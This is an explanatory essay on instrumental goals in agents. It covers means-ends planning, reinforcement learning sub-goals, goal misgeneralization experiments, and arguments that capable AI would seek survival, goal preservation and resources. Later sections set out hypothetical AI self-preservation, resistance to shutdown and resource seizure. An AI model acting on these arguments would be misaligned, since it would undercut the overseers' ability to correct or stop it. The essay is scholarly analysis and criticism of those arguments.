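# Instrumental goals in goal-directed agents: how they arise, how they are balanced, and whether a capable agent must be single-minded

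## What are instrumental goals, and what does it mean for an agent to be single-minded?

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. A final goal, often called a terminal goal, is something the agent pursues for its own sake. Someone who wants to catch a train also wants to find her shoes, but the shoes matter to her only because of the train. Philosophers have used this distinction since Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means, and it is now used in ethics, decision theory, planning research and the debate about advanced artificial intelligence. Some participants in that debate argue that a few instrumental goals, such as survival and resources, would help almost any agent, whatever its final goals.

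The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines an agent as an entity, usually a person, that can deliberate and act. A goal-directed agent chooses its actions for the outcomes it expects them to bring about. This suggests a rough test of whether an agent is goal-directed, which is to change only what it expects and see whether it acts differently.

### A drive to the shop

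Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, gives an everyday example in his essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. A man wants chocolate. He can drive to a supermarket that sells it, and his keys will let him into the car, so he puts them in his pocket. Then he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at that supermarket. Driving there would no longer get him chocolate, so he has no reason to get into the car or carry the keys. He takes them out of his pocket and orders a chocolate pizza instead.

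The man still wants chocolate and the car still runs, but his belief about what the drive would lead to has changed, so every step that depended on that belief immediately lost its value. Instrumental value always depends on expected consequences in this way. Yudkowsky's other example is a man who wants to give penicillin to his sister, who has pneumonia. If he believed the injection would kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her.

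A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation. The chocolate lover's policy might be to drive if the shop has chocolate and to phone for a pizza if it has none. He wants the same thing in both cases even though he acts differently, so a change in an agent's behavior is weak evidence that its final goals have changed.

One can look for a final goal by repeatedly asking why something is good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), helping people in need is good because it is good that they get what they need, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. If each thing derives its goodness from the next, the argument goes, the series must eventually reach something whose goodness doesn't derive from anything else. Some philosophers doubt that the line between final and instrumental goals is this clear,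 but most arguments about capable agents rely on the assumption that it is.

### Utility and expected utility

Decision theorists put numbers on all this. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent rarely knows which outcome an action will produce, so it needs probabilities as well. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

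EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

Here A is the action, o is a possible outcome, P(o | A) is the probability of that outcome given the action, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. In the penicillin case, Yudkowsky sets the utility of the sister's survival at 1 and of her death at 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets the drug and 0.3 if she does not. The expected utilities are therefore 0.9 and 0.3, so an agent that maximises expected utility gives her the drug.

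The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who thinks rain is 60 per cent likely and must decide whether to take an umbrella. If being dry but encumbered has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

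Most decision theorists today use "utility" to mean only a measure of what an agent prefers, which may be someone else's welfare. Some classical utilitarians used it to mean pleasure. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who insists that a mother looks after her son only because believing him well makes her happy. But a mother may die pushing her son out of the path of a truck. The philosopher answers that she must still have valued that choice above the others. This reply switches from the utility of outcomes to the expected utility of actions. Any agent that maximises expected utility picks the action it ranks highest, whatever outcomes it cares about. The mother's utility function can depend on whether her son is alive and not on her own state of mind.

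A final goal can also be outweighed and still be final. Yudkowsky would not save his sister if her recovery somehow caused a black hole to swallow the Earth. An outcome in this scheme is the whole course of events, so "she recovers and the Earth is gone" gets one low number. The agent still values her life when saving it doesn't bring about something so terrible.

In the formula, actions lead straight to outcomes and only outcomes have utility, so instrumental goals do not appear. They become useful when an agent has to plan, because no real agent can work out the consequences of every possible sequence of acts. If being inside the car nearly always allows one to drive, it saves effort to aim first at being inside and then look for ways of getting in. Yudkowsky calls this a shortcut in computation, and it can fail. For example, tearing off the car door with a steam shovel would get the man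 inside but defeat his purpose in getting in.

For the same reason, an agent that adds instrumental value to final value counts the same good twice. Suppose the chocolate is worth 1 to the driver, and he also assigns 1 each to the drive, the open car door and the keys because they help him get it. The trip then totals 4, while the pizza, with one phone call, totals 2. He would go by car although both plans end with the same chocolate, and he could raise the total further by adding errands to the route. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the value of means as parasitic on the value of the end. On this view, if A is good because of B, and so on down to Z, only Z adds value to the world, and a shorter route to Z would lose nothing. A man who enjoys driving may still count the enjoyment, since he values it for its own sake. He should also count the petrol and the lost hour, to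 the extent that they affect things he cares about.

### Criticising means and criticising ends

Immanuel Kant famously stated the basic rule for means in his *Groundwork* of 1785: whoever wills an end also wills, so far as reason governs him, the necessary means within his power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives a more careful version. A person is incoherent if she intends an end, believes she will achieve it only if she intends a certain means, but does not intend that means. The philosopher John Broome gives the example of a hotel guest who intends to live and knows that the building is on fire and that the window is the only way out. Yet he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. He has the facts right, but his reasoning has gone badly wrong.

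The principle applies only to means that are necessary for the end and that the agent needs to intend now. Someone who intends to go to Alaska need not intend to fly there if she could also go by sea, and a new doctoral student need not yet intend to hand in the final paperwork if she can trust herself to intend it when the time comes. On one common reading, the principle also lets an agent give up the end instead of taking the means, so a would-be poisoner can satisfy it by abandoning the murder. Other philosophers read it more strictly, as requiring the agent to take the means as long as she has the end. They then have to explain why a would-be poisoner would be rationally required to buy poison.

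Either way, the principle doesn't determine which ends an agent should have. A woman who wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a bottle of petrol, thinking it is gin, has chosen a bad means, and a friend can correct her by telling her what is in the bottle. A madman who wants a nuclear war and presses the button that will start one has chosen his means well, so anyone who objects to him has to object to his end.

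Philosophers have long disagreed about whether reason supports that objection. David Hume wrote that a preference cannot be contrary to reason unless it rests on a false belief, and he applied this even to preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. His opponents reply that some things are worth pursuing whatever a person wants, so the madman has no good reason to press the button. Standard decision theory does not address this disagreement, because it takes an agent's desires as given and is concerned with whether the agent's preferences are consistent with one another.

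The debate about advanced AI generally separates how well an agent pursues its ends from whether those ends are wise. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. An agent could be as intelligent as possible in this sense and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. "Capable" has the same sense here. A capable agent is good at finding and using means to its ends, but those ends may not be wise or even sane.

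### Four senses of "single-minded"

"Single-minded" can mean different things, and four meanings matter for understanding capable agents: having one final goal, having final goals that never change, refusing to drop a sub-goal, and never having enough of what the agent seeks. An agent can have any one of these traits without the other three.

A boy who goes through crazes has one final goal at a time. This month he cares only about filling a sticker album. He swaps with whoever has the stickers he needs, gives up on any friend who asks for too much in return, and is content once the album is full. Next month he cares only about learning a card trick.

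For example, a woman might have the same final goals all her adult life: her children's health, a decent garden, and a weekly game of chess. She drops any plan that stops working, and when all three goals are satisfied, she wants nothing more.

An agent can be single-minded in the sense that it refuses to drop a sub-goal. The man on his way to the supermarket hears the news about the earthquake, believes it, and drives on. He has plenty of other interests, his tastes change from year to year, and a single bar of chocolate would have satisfied him, but he will not abandon the trip.

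An agent may never have enough of what it pursues. For example, a rich collector buys paintings and horses, then loses interest in both and takes up wine and old maps. He walks away from any deal that goes badly, but he always wants more of whatever he is collecting at the time.

A standard example in debates about AI is an imaginary machine whose one final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would keep that goal, and no number of paperclips would be enough. Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to protect its final goals from change but routinely revise its sub-goals as it learns more. The machine would therefore stop digging an iron mine once the iron ran out, since continuing would mean making fewer paperclips.

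An agent with a modest-looking goal may also never have enough. Bostrom's example is an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it cannot be perfectly certain that there are 32 and that all of them meet the specification, so it keeps checking and may gather resources for further checks. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent never stops if checking has no downside and no other action has a higher expected utility. The example depends heavily on those two conditions. An agent with other things to do would soon find one of them more valuable than another check. In *faul_sname's Shortform*, the forum writer faul_sname contrasts open-ended maximisers with agents whose drives can be satisfied, as thirst can. faul_sname would rather work with the second kind because it is easier to foresee when such an agent might turn on a partner.

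Writers can easily talk past each other when they use "monomaniacal" for different traits. Yudkowsky uses it to refer to the number of final goals. He has rejected it as a description of the paperclip machine, arguing that a machine that wanted a hundred things would be just as dangerous as a machine that wanted one. *AI agents have contextual utility functions* quotes him and grants the point about numbers, but applies the word to an agent whose values never change in any context. An agent with a hundred permanent goals would be monomaniacal by that definition but not by Yudkowsky's.

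The dispute about capable agents concerns all four traits. Some think capability makes an agent single-minded, because an agent with shifting or conflicting goals undoes its own work and falls behind agents that pursue their goals consistently. Others think capability makes an agent flexible, or at least allows it to be, and that an agent can excel at every task it takes on while wanting different things in different situations.

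## How does an agent come to have sub-goals that nobody gave it?

Artificial agents acquire sub-goals that their designers never listed, just as the man who wanted chocolate came to care about his car keys without being told to. Some agents work out these sub-goals while planning. Others pick them up in training and may keep pursuing them in situations where they no longer help.

### Planning by removing differences

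The General Problem Solver (GPS) was an early AI program that generated its own sub-goals. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, developed it in the late 1950s and 1960s as a computer model of how people solve problems of any kind, according to the textbook chapter *An Information Processing Perspective on Problem-Solving*. GPS uses means-ends analysis, in which it compares the present state with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks for an operation that reduces that kind of difference. If the operation will not work yet, GPS adopts a new goal of creating the conditions it needs.

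Newell and Simon gave the example of a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is distance, which a car can reduce. But the car needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, and he has to tell the shop that he needs one, so he now wants a telephone.

GPS did the same with formulas. *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces its steps in a logic proof. Near the end, the program has "(P or Q) and R" and needs "(Q or P) and R". It finds that the left-hand parts differ and adopts the goal of reducing that difference. It then picks the rule that swaps the two sides of an "or", checks that the rule fits the left-hand part, and applies it. The result matches the target, which completes the proof. Earlier, GPS considers another sub-goal and rejects it as no easier than one it already has. Without a check like this,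 a program could keep replacing each problem with an equally hard one forever.

The sub-goals were new, but the programmers had to tell GPS which differences to look for and which operations reduce them. The method also has trouble when reaching the goal requires moving away from it for a while, as when a ferryman must bring a passenger back across the river. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, still thought that means-ends problem solving could serve as a general description of the structure of human thought, but that the theory needs a notion of strength to explain why people's behavior varies and why they get better with practice.

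### Value passed back from the goal

Means-ends analysis in this simple form does not weigh probabilities or costs. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, does both. Its central formula is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. In slightly simplified notation, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, give it as:

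V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

Here s is the present state, a is an action, r(s, a) is the immediate reward the agent expects, and s′ is a state that may come next. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the expected discounted value of the next state. A state that brings no reward itself can still have a high value because it can lead to later rewards.

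Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 if a door opens and 0 otherwise. The door opens with probability 0.9 if the agent has the key and 0.2 if it does not. Trying to get the key subtracts 0.1 from the agent's total reward and succeeds with probability 0.8. The agent has one attempt at the key and one at the door, and there is no discounting.

The calculation starts at the end. Standing at the door with the key is worth 0.9, and standing there without it is worth 0.2. One step earlier, the agent can go straight to the door, which is worth 0.2, or try for the key first:

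−0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.66

Trying for the key is worth far more than going straight to the door, so getting the key becomes a sub-goal, although the reward is only for opening the door and nobody gave the agent the goal of getting the key. The agent would accept any penalty below 0.56 for the attempt. If the lock were so worn that the door opened with probability 0.85 without a key, trying for the key would be worth 0.79 and going straight to the door would be worth 0.85. The agent would then ignore the key, even though its final goal had not changed.

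The 0.9 is the value of the door's reward one step earlier, so nothing is counted twice. The calculation can also continue backwards. If the key is in a locker that takes a coin, then having a coin also acquires value. Remaining switched on does too, if an agent that is switched off cannot open doors.

Computers often solve the equation by applying it repeatedly. Sutton and colleagues used a grid of four rooms joined by narrow hallways, in which each move goes in the intended direction two times out of three. They gave the goal a starting value of 1 and every other cell 0, then recalculated every cell in repeated sweeps. Accurate values spread outwards by one cell per sweep. After two sweeps most of the grid was still at zero, so an agent in a distant room could not have used the values to choose a direction.

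### Doorways and other useful places

A person crossing a building thinks about doors and corridors before individual steps. Sutton and colleagues gave their agent a similar ability through what they called options. An option consists of a policy, a rule for when to stop, and a set of states in which the agent may start it. For example, an option for opening a door has a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob. It ends when the door is open, and the agent can start it only where there is a door.

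The researchers supplied two options for each room, one for reaching each of its hallways. When the goal was in a hallway, two sweeps were now enough to give every cell an accurate value and the agent a complete, optimal policy. They acknowledged that this was a favorable case. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could never reach it, but combining those options with single steps produced nearly correct values everywhere by the fourth sweep. Options make the best result quicker to find, although badly chosen ones can slow planning. They do not improve that result, because single steps can always do as well in the end.

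Sutton and colleagues took the sub-goals as given and left open the problem of where they come from. McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, had an agent find its own. The agent compares its past attempts and looks for places that lie on the successful paths but not on the failed ones. If the agent starts in one room and the goal is in the next, every successful path goes through the doorway, but the paths differ elsewhere. Such a place is a bottleneck, and when the agent finds one, it learns an option for getting there.

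Routines for reaching other landmarks may slow learning. Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, simulated agents learning a route through several rooms. An agent with ready-made routines for reaching the doorways learned much faster than one with no routines, but an agent with routines for reaching the corners learned much more slowly than either. Each routine adds one more choice wherever it is available, so it helps only if it is useful often enough to outweigh the extra choice.

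Solway and colleagues also worked out what makes a set of sub-goals the best. They imagined an agent that must be able to travel between any two places on a map. For each way of dividing the map into regions, they calculated the share of the agent's possible policies that would produce the best behavior on every trip. The best division is the one with the largest share, and it also minimizes the average (geometric mean) number of attempts the agent needs to find a solution by trial and error. In their examples, the best divisions split the map at bottlenecks.

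They then tested whether people find the same divisions. Forty volunteers learned a town of ten locations by memorizing which ones were next to each other, without ever seeing a map. Every location had exactly three neighbors, so none stood out. The volunteers then chose a site for a bus stop that would speed up later deliveries. After an adjustment for chance, they chose the two bottleneck locations first 4.4 times as often as the others. In another experiment, 35 people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Two solutions were equally short, but one crossed fewer boundaries between the regions that the theory identified. Seventeen people mostly used the solution with fewer crossings, and seven mostly used the other.

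The bus-stop result is good evidence that people notice bottlenecks, but it does not show why they use them. In *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, Tomov and colleagues (2020) applied a rival theory to the same experiment. Under that theory, people infer clusters of closely connected places. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) noted in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* that most theories predict the same sub-goals when a town has such an obvious bottleneck.

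Correa and colleagues propose that people choose sub-goals to save effort in planning. Someone walking from work to an unfamiliar post office may first head for a café she knows, because the route from there is easier to work out. Their model adds the length of the resulting path to the time spent searching for it, and the best set of sub-goals has the lowest total, averaged over all the trips a person might have to make. Which sub-goals are best depends on how the agent searches. A stop halfway helps an agent that searches methodically, because it splits one long problem into two short ones. It slows an agent that wanders at random, which might otherwise have stumbled on the goal without passing through the halfway point.

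To compare the theories, the researchers drew 30 maps at random from a large set and analyzed the answers of 806 people. Participants made 30 trips, seeing only the connections from their current location, and then said which places they would use as sub-goals. Of the theories about which sub-goals would be best, the one based on planning effort and a methodical search predicted the answers most accurately. A simple measure, how often a place lies on the shortest paths between other places, was even more accurate. Its predictions closely resemble that theory's, so people may be using something like it as a shortcut.

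This evidence is limited because the instructions suggested that sub-goals might be helpful and the main measure was self-report. When a trip had several equally short routes, people's routes had passed through the sub-goal they later named in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 70.5 per cent expected by chance. So the reports reflect how people moved, but the difference is small. The study is better evidence of which places people pick as sub-goals than of how much they rely on them.

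### Plans inside a trained network

A neural network can also learn to plan without a built-in planning procedure. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network had no explicit model of the game for trying out moves in advance, and it learned entirely by trial and error over 250 million steps.

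The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the network's future behavior from its internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would step there later and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would leave the square and in which direction. Both did far better than similar classifiers given only the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets before the network had made the moves.

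Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, much as value spreads back from a goal. In some levels the network began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the network stand still for five steps, the predicted routes became more accurate, which suggests it used the time to improve its plan.

A probe might pick up a pattern that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues altered the network's activity directly. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally took the short one. They added signals for "never" on the short route and a signal pointing down the long one. When they did this in the network's last layer, the player took the long route and still solved the level 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent for random signals of similar size. For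 box-pushing routes, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent. The effect on boxes was weaker in the first layer, at 56.2 against 31.5 per cent.

These interventions are strong evidence that the network follows an internal plan. Each square on a planned route is a small sub-goal, because the network steers a box there only to get it to the target. However, the researchers chose in advance what the probes would look for, so the network may also plan in ways they did not test. They found signs of planning in a second game and in another type of network, but it is still unknown whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in any environment.

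### When a means becomes an end

The agent in the door example recalculates, so it drops the key as soon as the key stops helping, but an agent that has learned from rewards may not. In the best-known demonstration, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes containing keys and chests (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Opening a chest used up one key. The agent got a reward for every chest it opened and nothing for picking up keys.

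In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so another key nearly always let the agent open another chest. After training, the agent faced twice as many keys as chests. Half the keys were now useless, yet it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

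Seeking keys was a good policy throughout training. Keys were also a target more often than chests were, which probably made the habit easier to learn. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares a reward for chests alone with a reward for both keys and chests. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two rewards lead to nearly the same behavior. In most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, the reward for both leads to long detours for keys. An agent that has seen only mazes where chests outnumber keys therefore has almost no evidence about which reward its designers intended.

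It is less clear whether the agent wanted keys for their own sake. Several inner goals could produce the same behavior, and Langosco and colleagues claim only that collecting keys is a plausible description of what the agent was pursuing. It may have learned that keys are worth getting without learning why. But in practice it treated keys as an end, since it kept collecting them even with the surplus visible, whereas the chocolate lover put his keys back once they were no use to him.

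The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that a simple agent may come to value keys, but that a more capable system, trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge, is much less likely to. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and leave the chests closed, and it answered that this would be counterproductive because only chests earn points.

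Other experiments by Langosco and colleagues partly support him. They trained an agent to fetch a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right even when the coin was somewhere else. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The levels already varied widely in layout, but the agent also needed to see cases in which going right did not lead to the coin. In a maze with cheese in the top right corner, the researchers had to scatter the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on the corner.

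Broad training therefore helps to the extent that it separates the means from the end, and nobody can check this for every means and end. GPT-4o's answer is also weak evidence, because a system that can explain a mistake may still make it after being rewarded for something similar.

Learning to value a means can even help an agent. Langosco and colleagues cite earlier work showing that agents with limited experience or computing power often do better at the true goal when they train on a substitute for it. They compare this with evolution, which favored whatever led to more descendants but produced people who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

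The psychologist Gordon Allport described a similar change within a single human life in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). A man goes to sea to earn a living. Years later he is a rich banker who no longer needs a sailor's wages, but he still longs for the sea. A miser who first saved money for what it could buy keeps saving long after he has stopped buying anything. Allport argued that such motives become independent of the needs that first produced them.

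A skeptic can reply that the sea is still a means for the banker, now to a different end such as excitement or a memory of his youth. This is hard to rule out because no one can list everything a person gets from a voyage. The key-collecting agent is a clearer example because its designers wrote the reward and know that spare keys add nothing to it.

If Allport is right, the word "instrumental" may describe only how a drive began. Bostrom's paperclip machine would abandon an exhausted mine, but a machine that had learned to dig because digging had always been useful might keep digging. It might also have more final goals than its designers intended, as the agent in the maze apparently did when it came to pursue keys as well as chests.

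## Why would agents with different final goals adopt the same sub-goals?

A door key helps an agent that wants to open the door, but not one that wants to water plants. But both agents can get more done if they stay switched on, and money could help both. A sub-goal that helps with a wide range of final goals is called a convergent instrumental goal.

Philosophers relied on the idea long before anyone applied it to machines. John Rawls built part of his theory of justice on "primary goods", which people would want whatever else they hoped to do in life. On one common reading, Kant argued that everyone has a reason to help others because everyone, whatever their goals, will sometimes need help. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that these older arguments gave people reasons to do things that are good on the whole, while the version in the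 debate about AI leads to much more worrying conclusions.

### Five sub-goals for almost any agent

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro imagined a chess-playing robot built without special precautions. He predicted that it would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would have to program in these behaviors, because the robot can't win games while it is off and plays better with more computing power. Omohundro expected nearly any advanced goal-driven system to protect itself, preserve its utility function, improve itself and gather resources. He called these tendencies drives and wrote that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted" (quoted in Clark, *The Veto Variable*, 2026).

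Bostrom turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain sub-goals would help an agent achieve its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Nobody has a drive to file a tax return, for example, but most people have good reason to, because not filing causes trouble that gets in the way of almost everything else they want.

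His list has five items, and he gives a reason for each:

- **Survival.** An agent with a goal that lies in the future can usually do more for it by still being there. The agent need not value its own existence for its own sake.
- **Goal preservation.** An agent that keeps its present final goals will go on working for them. For software that can copy itself, Bostrom thinks this matters more than survival, because losing one copy costs little if another carries on with the same goals. He allows for exceptions, and philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals at all.
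- **Self-improvement.** An agent that reasons better makes better decisions. But thinking has costs, and an agent with reliable expert advice may not need much intelligence of its own. The larva of the sea squirt swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good, and then digests part of its brain.
- **Technology.** Better tools produce more of what an agent wants from the same materials. Whether a tool is better depends on the agent's ends and situation, however. The handloom weavers who fought mechanical looms may have had sound instrumental reasons, because the looms made their skills worthless.
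- **Resources.** With advanced technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal.

Bostrom takes the argument about resources furthest. An agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet could still use material from other stars to build defenses for the planet and computers that work out better ways of running it. One self-copying space probe would be enough to start the expansion, so the extra material would be worth having even if each ton helped only slightly. The argument is weaker for an agent that would need a lot of resources to travel through space, or for one that arrives after its rivals have taken everything. Bostrom admits that nobody fully understands how competition between several such agents would change their reasons to acquire resources.

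### Counting end states

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to prove a result of this kind mathematically. In a small case that shows the main idea, an agent can either shut down, which leads to one end state, or stay on and choose among three others. If we give each end state a random value, independently and from the same range of numbers, each of the four is equally likely to be the best. In three cases out of four, the agent therefore stays on to reach the best one, although nobody gave it any wish to survive.

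The advantage comes entirely from being able to choose later. If the agent compares shutdown with just one other end state, shutdown is better half the time. An agent that stayed on but then had to accept a random one of the three states would gain nothing on average. But if it could choose among 99 end states, it would stay on in 99 cases out of 100.

Counting gives the same result without drawing numbers at random. There are 24 ways to assign the values 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the four end states. Shutdown gets the 3 in six of them, and one of the other states gets it in the remaining 18. Turner and colleagues use "most" in roughly this sense. They start from any beliefs about what an agent's rewards might be, swap the rewards among the states, and count the arrangements that favor each action.

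Their general theorem, which Thorstad restates in simplified form, concerns an agent that moves step by step through a finite number of states, collecting a reward in each and discounting later rewards. Every policy produces a record of how often the agent visits each state, with later visits counting for less. Multiplying each state's reward by its entry in the record and adding the results gives the policy's value.

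Suppose two actions lead into separate parts of the environment, and the agent can enter each part only by taking the action that leads there. Suppose also that, if we swap the names of some states, every record available in the second part is also available in the first, so the first part offers at least as many options. Turner and colleagues proved that, at any discount rate, at least as many arrangements of the rewards favor the first action as favor the second. A shutdown state leads only to itself and so allows just one record, which is why most arrangements favor staying on.

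They proved a similar result about power, which they define as follows:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the value of the best policy starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s already, and E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. The fraction in front keeps the number finite as the discount rate γ approaches 1. An agent has power in this sense when it is well placed to achieve many different goals. Those goals include saving whales, as Thorstad notes, so power need not harm anyone. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents that discount the future very little would tend to accumulate resources in ways that harm others, but the theorem does not establish this.

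The theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally and that shutdown is a single state. Thorstad challenges the second assumption. He imagines that the designers replace the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. In the small example, if Dreamland has four end states and staying out still has three, the best end state is in Dreamland four times out of seven. By the same reasoning, most agents would then choose to count sheep. One could reply that a sensible agent would value all the dreams about equally, but that would make the number of states an action leads to a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the original argument that agents would avoid shutdown relied on that number.

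Tarsney (2025) gives a better answer in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which compares what an agent can bring about if it survives with what it can bring about if it is destroyed. An agent that no longer exists cannot affect anything. If it survives, it can still choose to do nothing, and events will then go roughly as they would have gone without it. Survival therefore lets the agent bring about roughly the same outcome as its destruction would, and usually other outcomes too. For an agent that cares only about the world outside Dreamland, the same argument counts against going in, however many dreams there are. The argument is an idealization, since the presence of an idle machine may change how people act.

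### Resources from places an agent does not care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a model to examine whether a powerful machine with no interest in humanity would leave it alone, as some people hope. The model divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action for every region and decides how to share its resources among them. Some actions need resources, and some produce them. The agent gives a value to the final state of each region and picks the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if it gives every possible state of that region the same value.

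The paper's central idea is a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that may need resources to start but does not use them up, and that produces new ones along the way. For example, making solar panels takes energy, but the panels later replace it.

Suppose a machine wants paperclips in its factory, doesn't care about the forest next door, and has some idle energy. If it uses that energy to clear the forest for solar panels, it gets the energy back plus enough for three more paperclips. It loses nothing it values, so it clears the forest. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan like this a "cheap lunch". They proved that adding one in a region the agent doesn't care about never lowers the agent's total utility, as long as the plan uses only resources that would otherwise be idle. Total utility rises if the new resources make a better plan possible elsewhere.

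An agent's indifference to something therefore doesn't protect it, and a little concern may not either. The machine will clear the forest for three paperclips if it values the standing forest as much as two, but not if it values the forest as much as five. The model also predicts that an agent will trade with others only as long as trade brings it more than taking what they have.

These results assume that the agent gains more resources than it uses up in getting them, and that extra resources never hinder it. A machine that had to fight the forest's owners, or neglect its factory while it cleared the land, might do better to leave the forest alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also assume that regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, which they admit is not entirely realistic. For example, smoke from a burning forest could reach the factory.

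### How much is enough?

More energy or money seems to help with any goal. Sharadin thinks it seems that way because we leave a comparison unfinished. On the usual view, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but we still have to specify the baseline for "more likely".

The obvious tests of whether an action promotes a goal all fail. One test is whether the action makes the goal more likely than doing nothing would. Suppose a man will get a job only if he does nothing after applying. Doing nothing then gets him the job, but it cannot make the job more likely than doing nothing would. Another test is whether the action makes the goal more likely than not taking that action would. Suppose a letter to either the department chair or the dean would secure the job, and the man would write to the dean if he did not write to the chair. Writing to the chair guarantees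 him the job, but it fails this test because he would get the job either way.

Another test compares his chances before and after he acts. Suppose he now has the job and wants tenure. He will probably publish regularly, so his chance is about 91 per cent. Publishing only now and then would lower it to 75 per cent, so by this test it works against tenure. That is absurd, because publishing nothing would leave him almost no chance. Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only compared with a particular alternative.

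Seizing an extreme amount of resources rather than none would help with almost any goal, but an agent will rarely have only those two options. Seizing an extreme amount rather than a moderate one would be a frightening sub-goal, but it isn't true that this would help with almost any goal. In Sharadin's example, he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now, and having a million dollars would make him no more likely to succeed than having one dollar. He adds that almost anyone has a reason to eat people rather than poison, but that this is no reason to be afraid of them. He also considers another account, on which an action promotes a goal by bringing the world closer to matching it, and argues that this does not rescue Bostrom's conclusion either.

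Bostrom's example of an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips suggests a reply. That agent could always use more resources to check its count again, so having a vast amount rather than a moderate amount would make success very slightly more likely. The same might hold for gum if the buyer could pay someone to make sure the store was open. But this works only if the agent gives up nothing it cares about to get the resources. Someone who wants gum right now would have to wait for it if they made a million dollars first.

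Sharadin's point therefore holds for goals with a deadline and for agents that are satisfied once success is likely enough, but not for an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. The case for extreme acquisition depends on the agent being single-minded in the sense that no amount is ever enough for it. This is a much stronger assumption about the agent's goals than Bostrom's thesis was supposed to need.

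### What random desires favor

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* assumes, for the sake of argument, that we know nothing about an agent's desires and can treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. Gallow calls this agent Sia and works out how she would choose. Each complete course of events has some value for her, and we can't infer the value of one from the value of another. In any single decision, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of two given acts to the other, even if one is conquering the world and the other is dancing the Macarena.

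When Sia has more than two options or makes several choices in a row, Gallow finds that she does tend to leave less to chance, keep her present desires, and make choices that give her more choices later.

Sia tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance because the expected utility of an uncertain act is an average over many outcomes, and good and bad outcomes partly cancel out. An act with a sure result can have very high or very low utility, so it is more often the best option. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's examples with three acts, the act that leaves least to chance is best about 38 per cent of the time, and the others about 33 and 29 per cent. This tendency might even count against self-improvement, because Sia cannot easily foresee what she would do once she was smarter.

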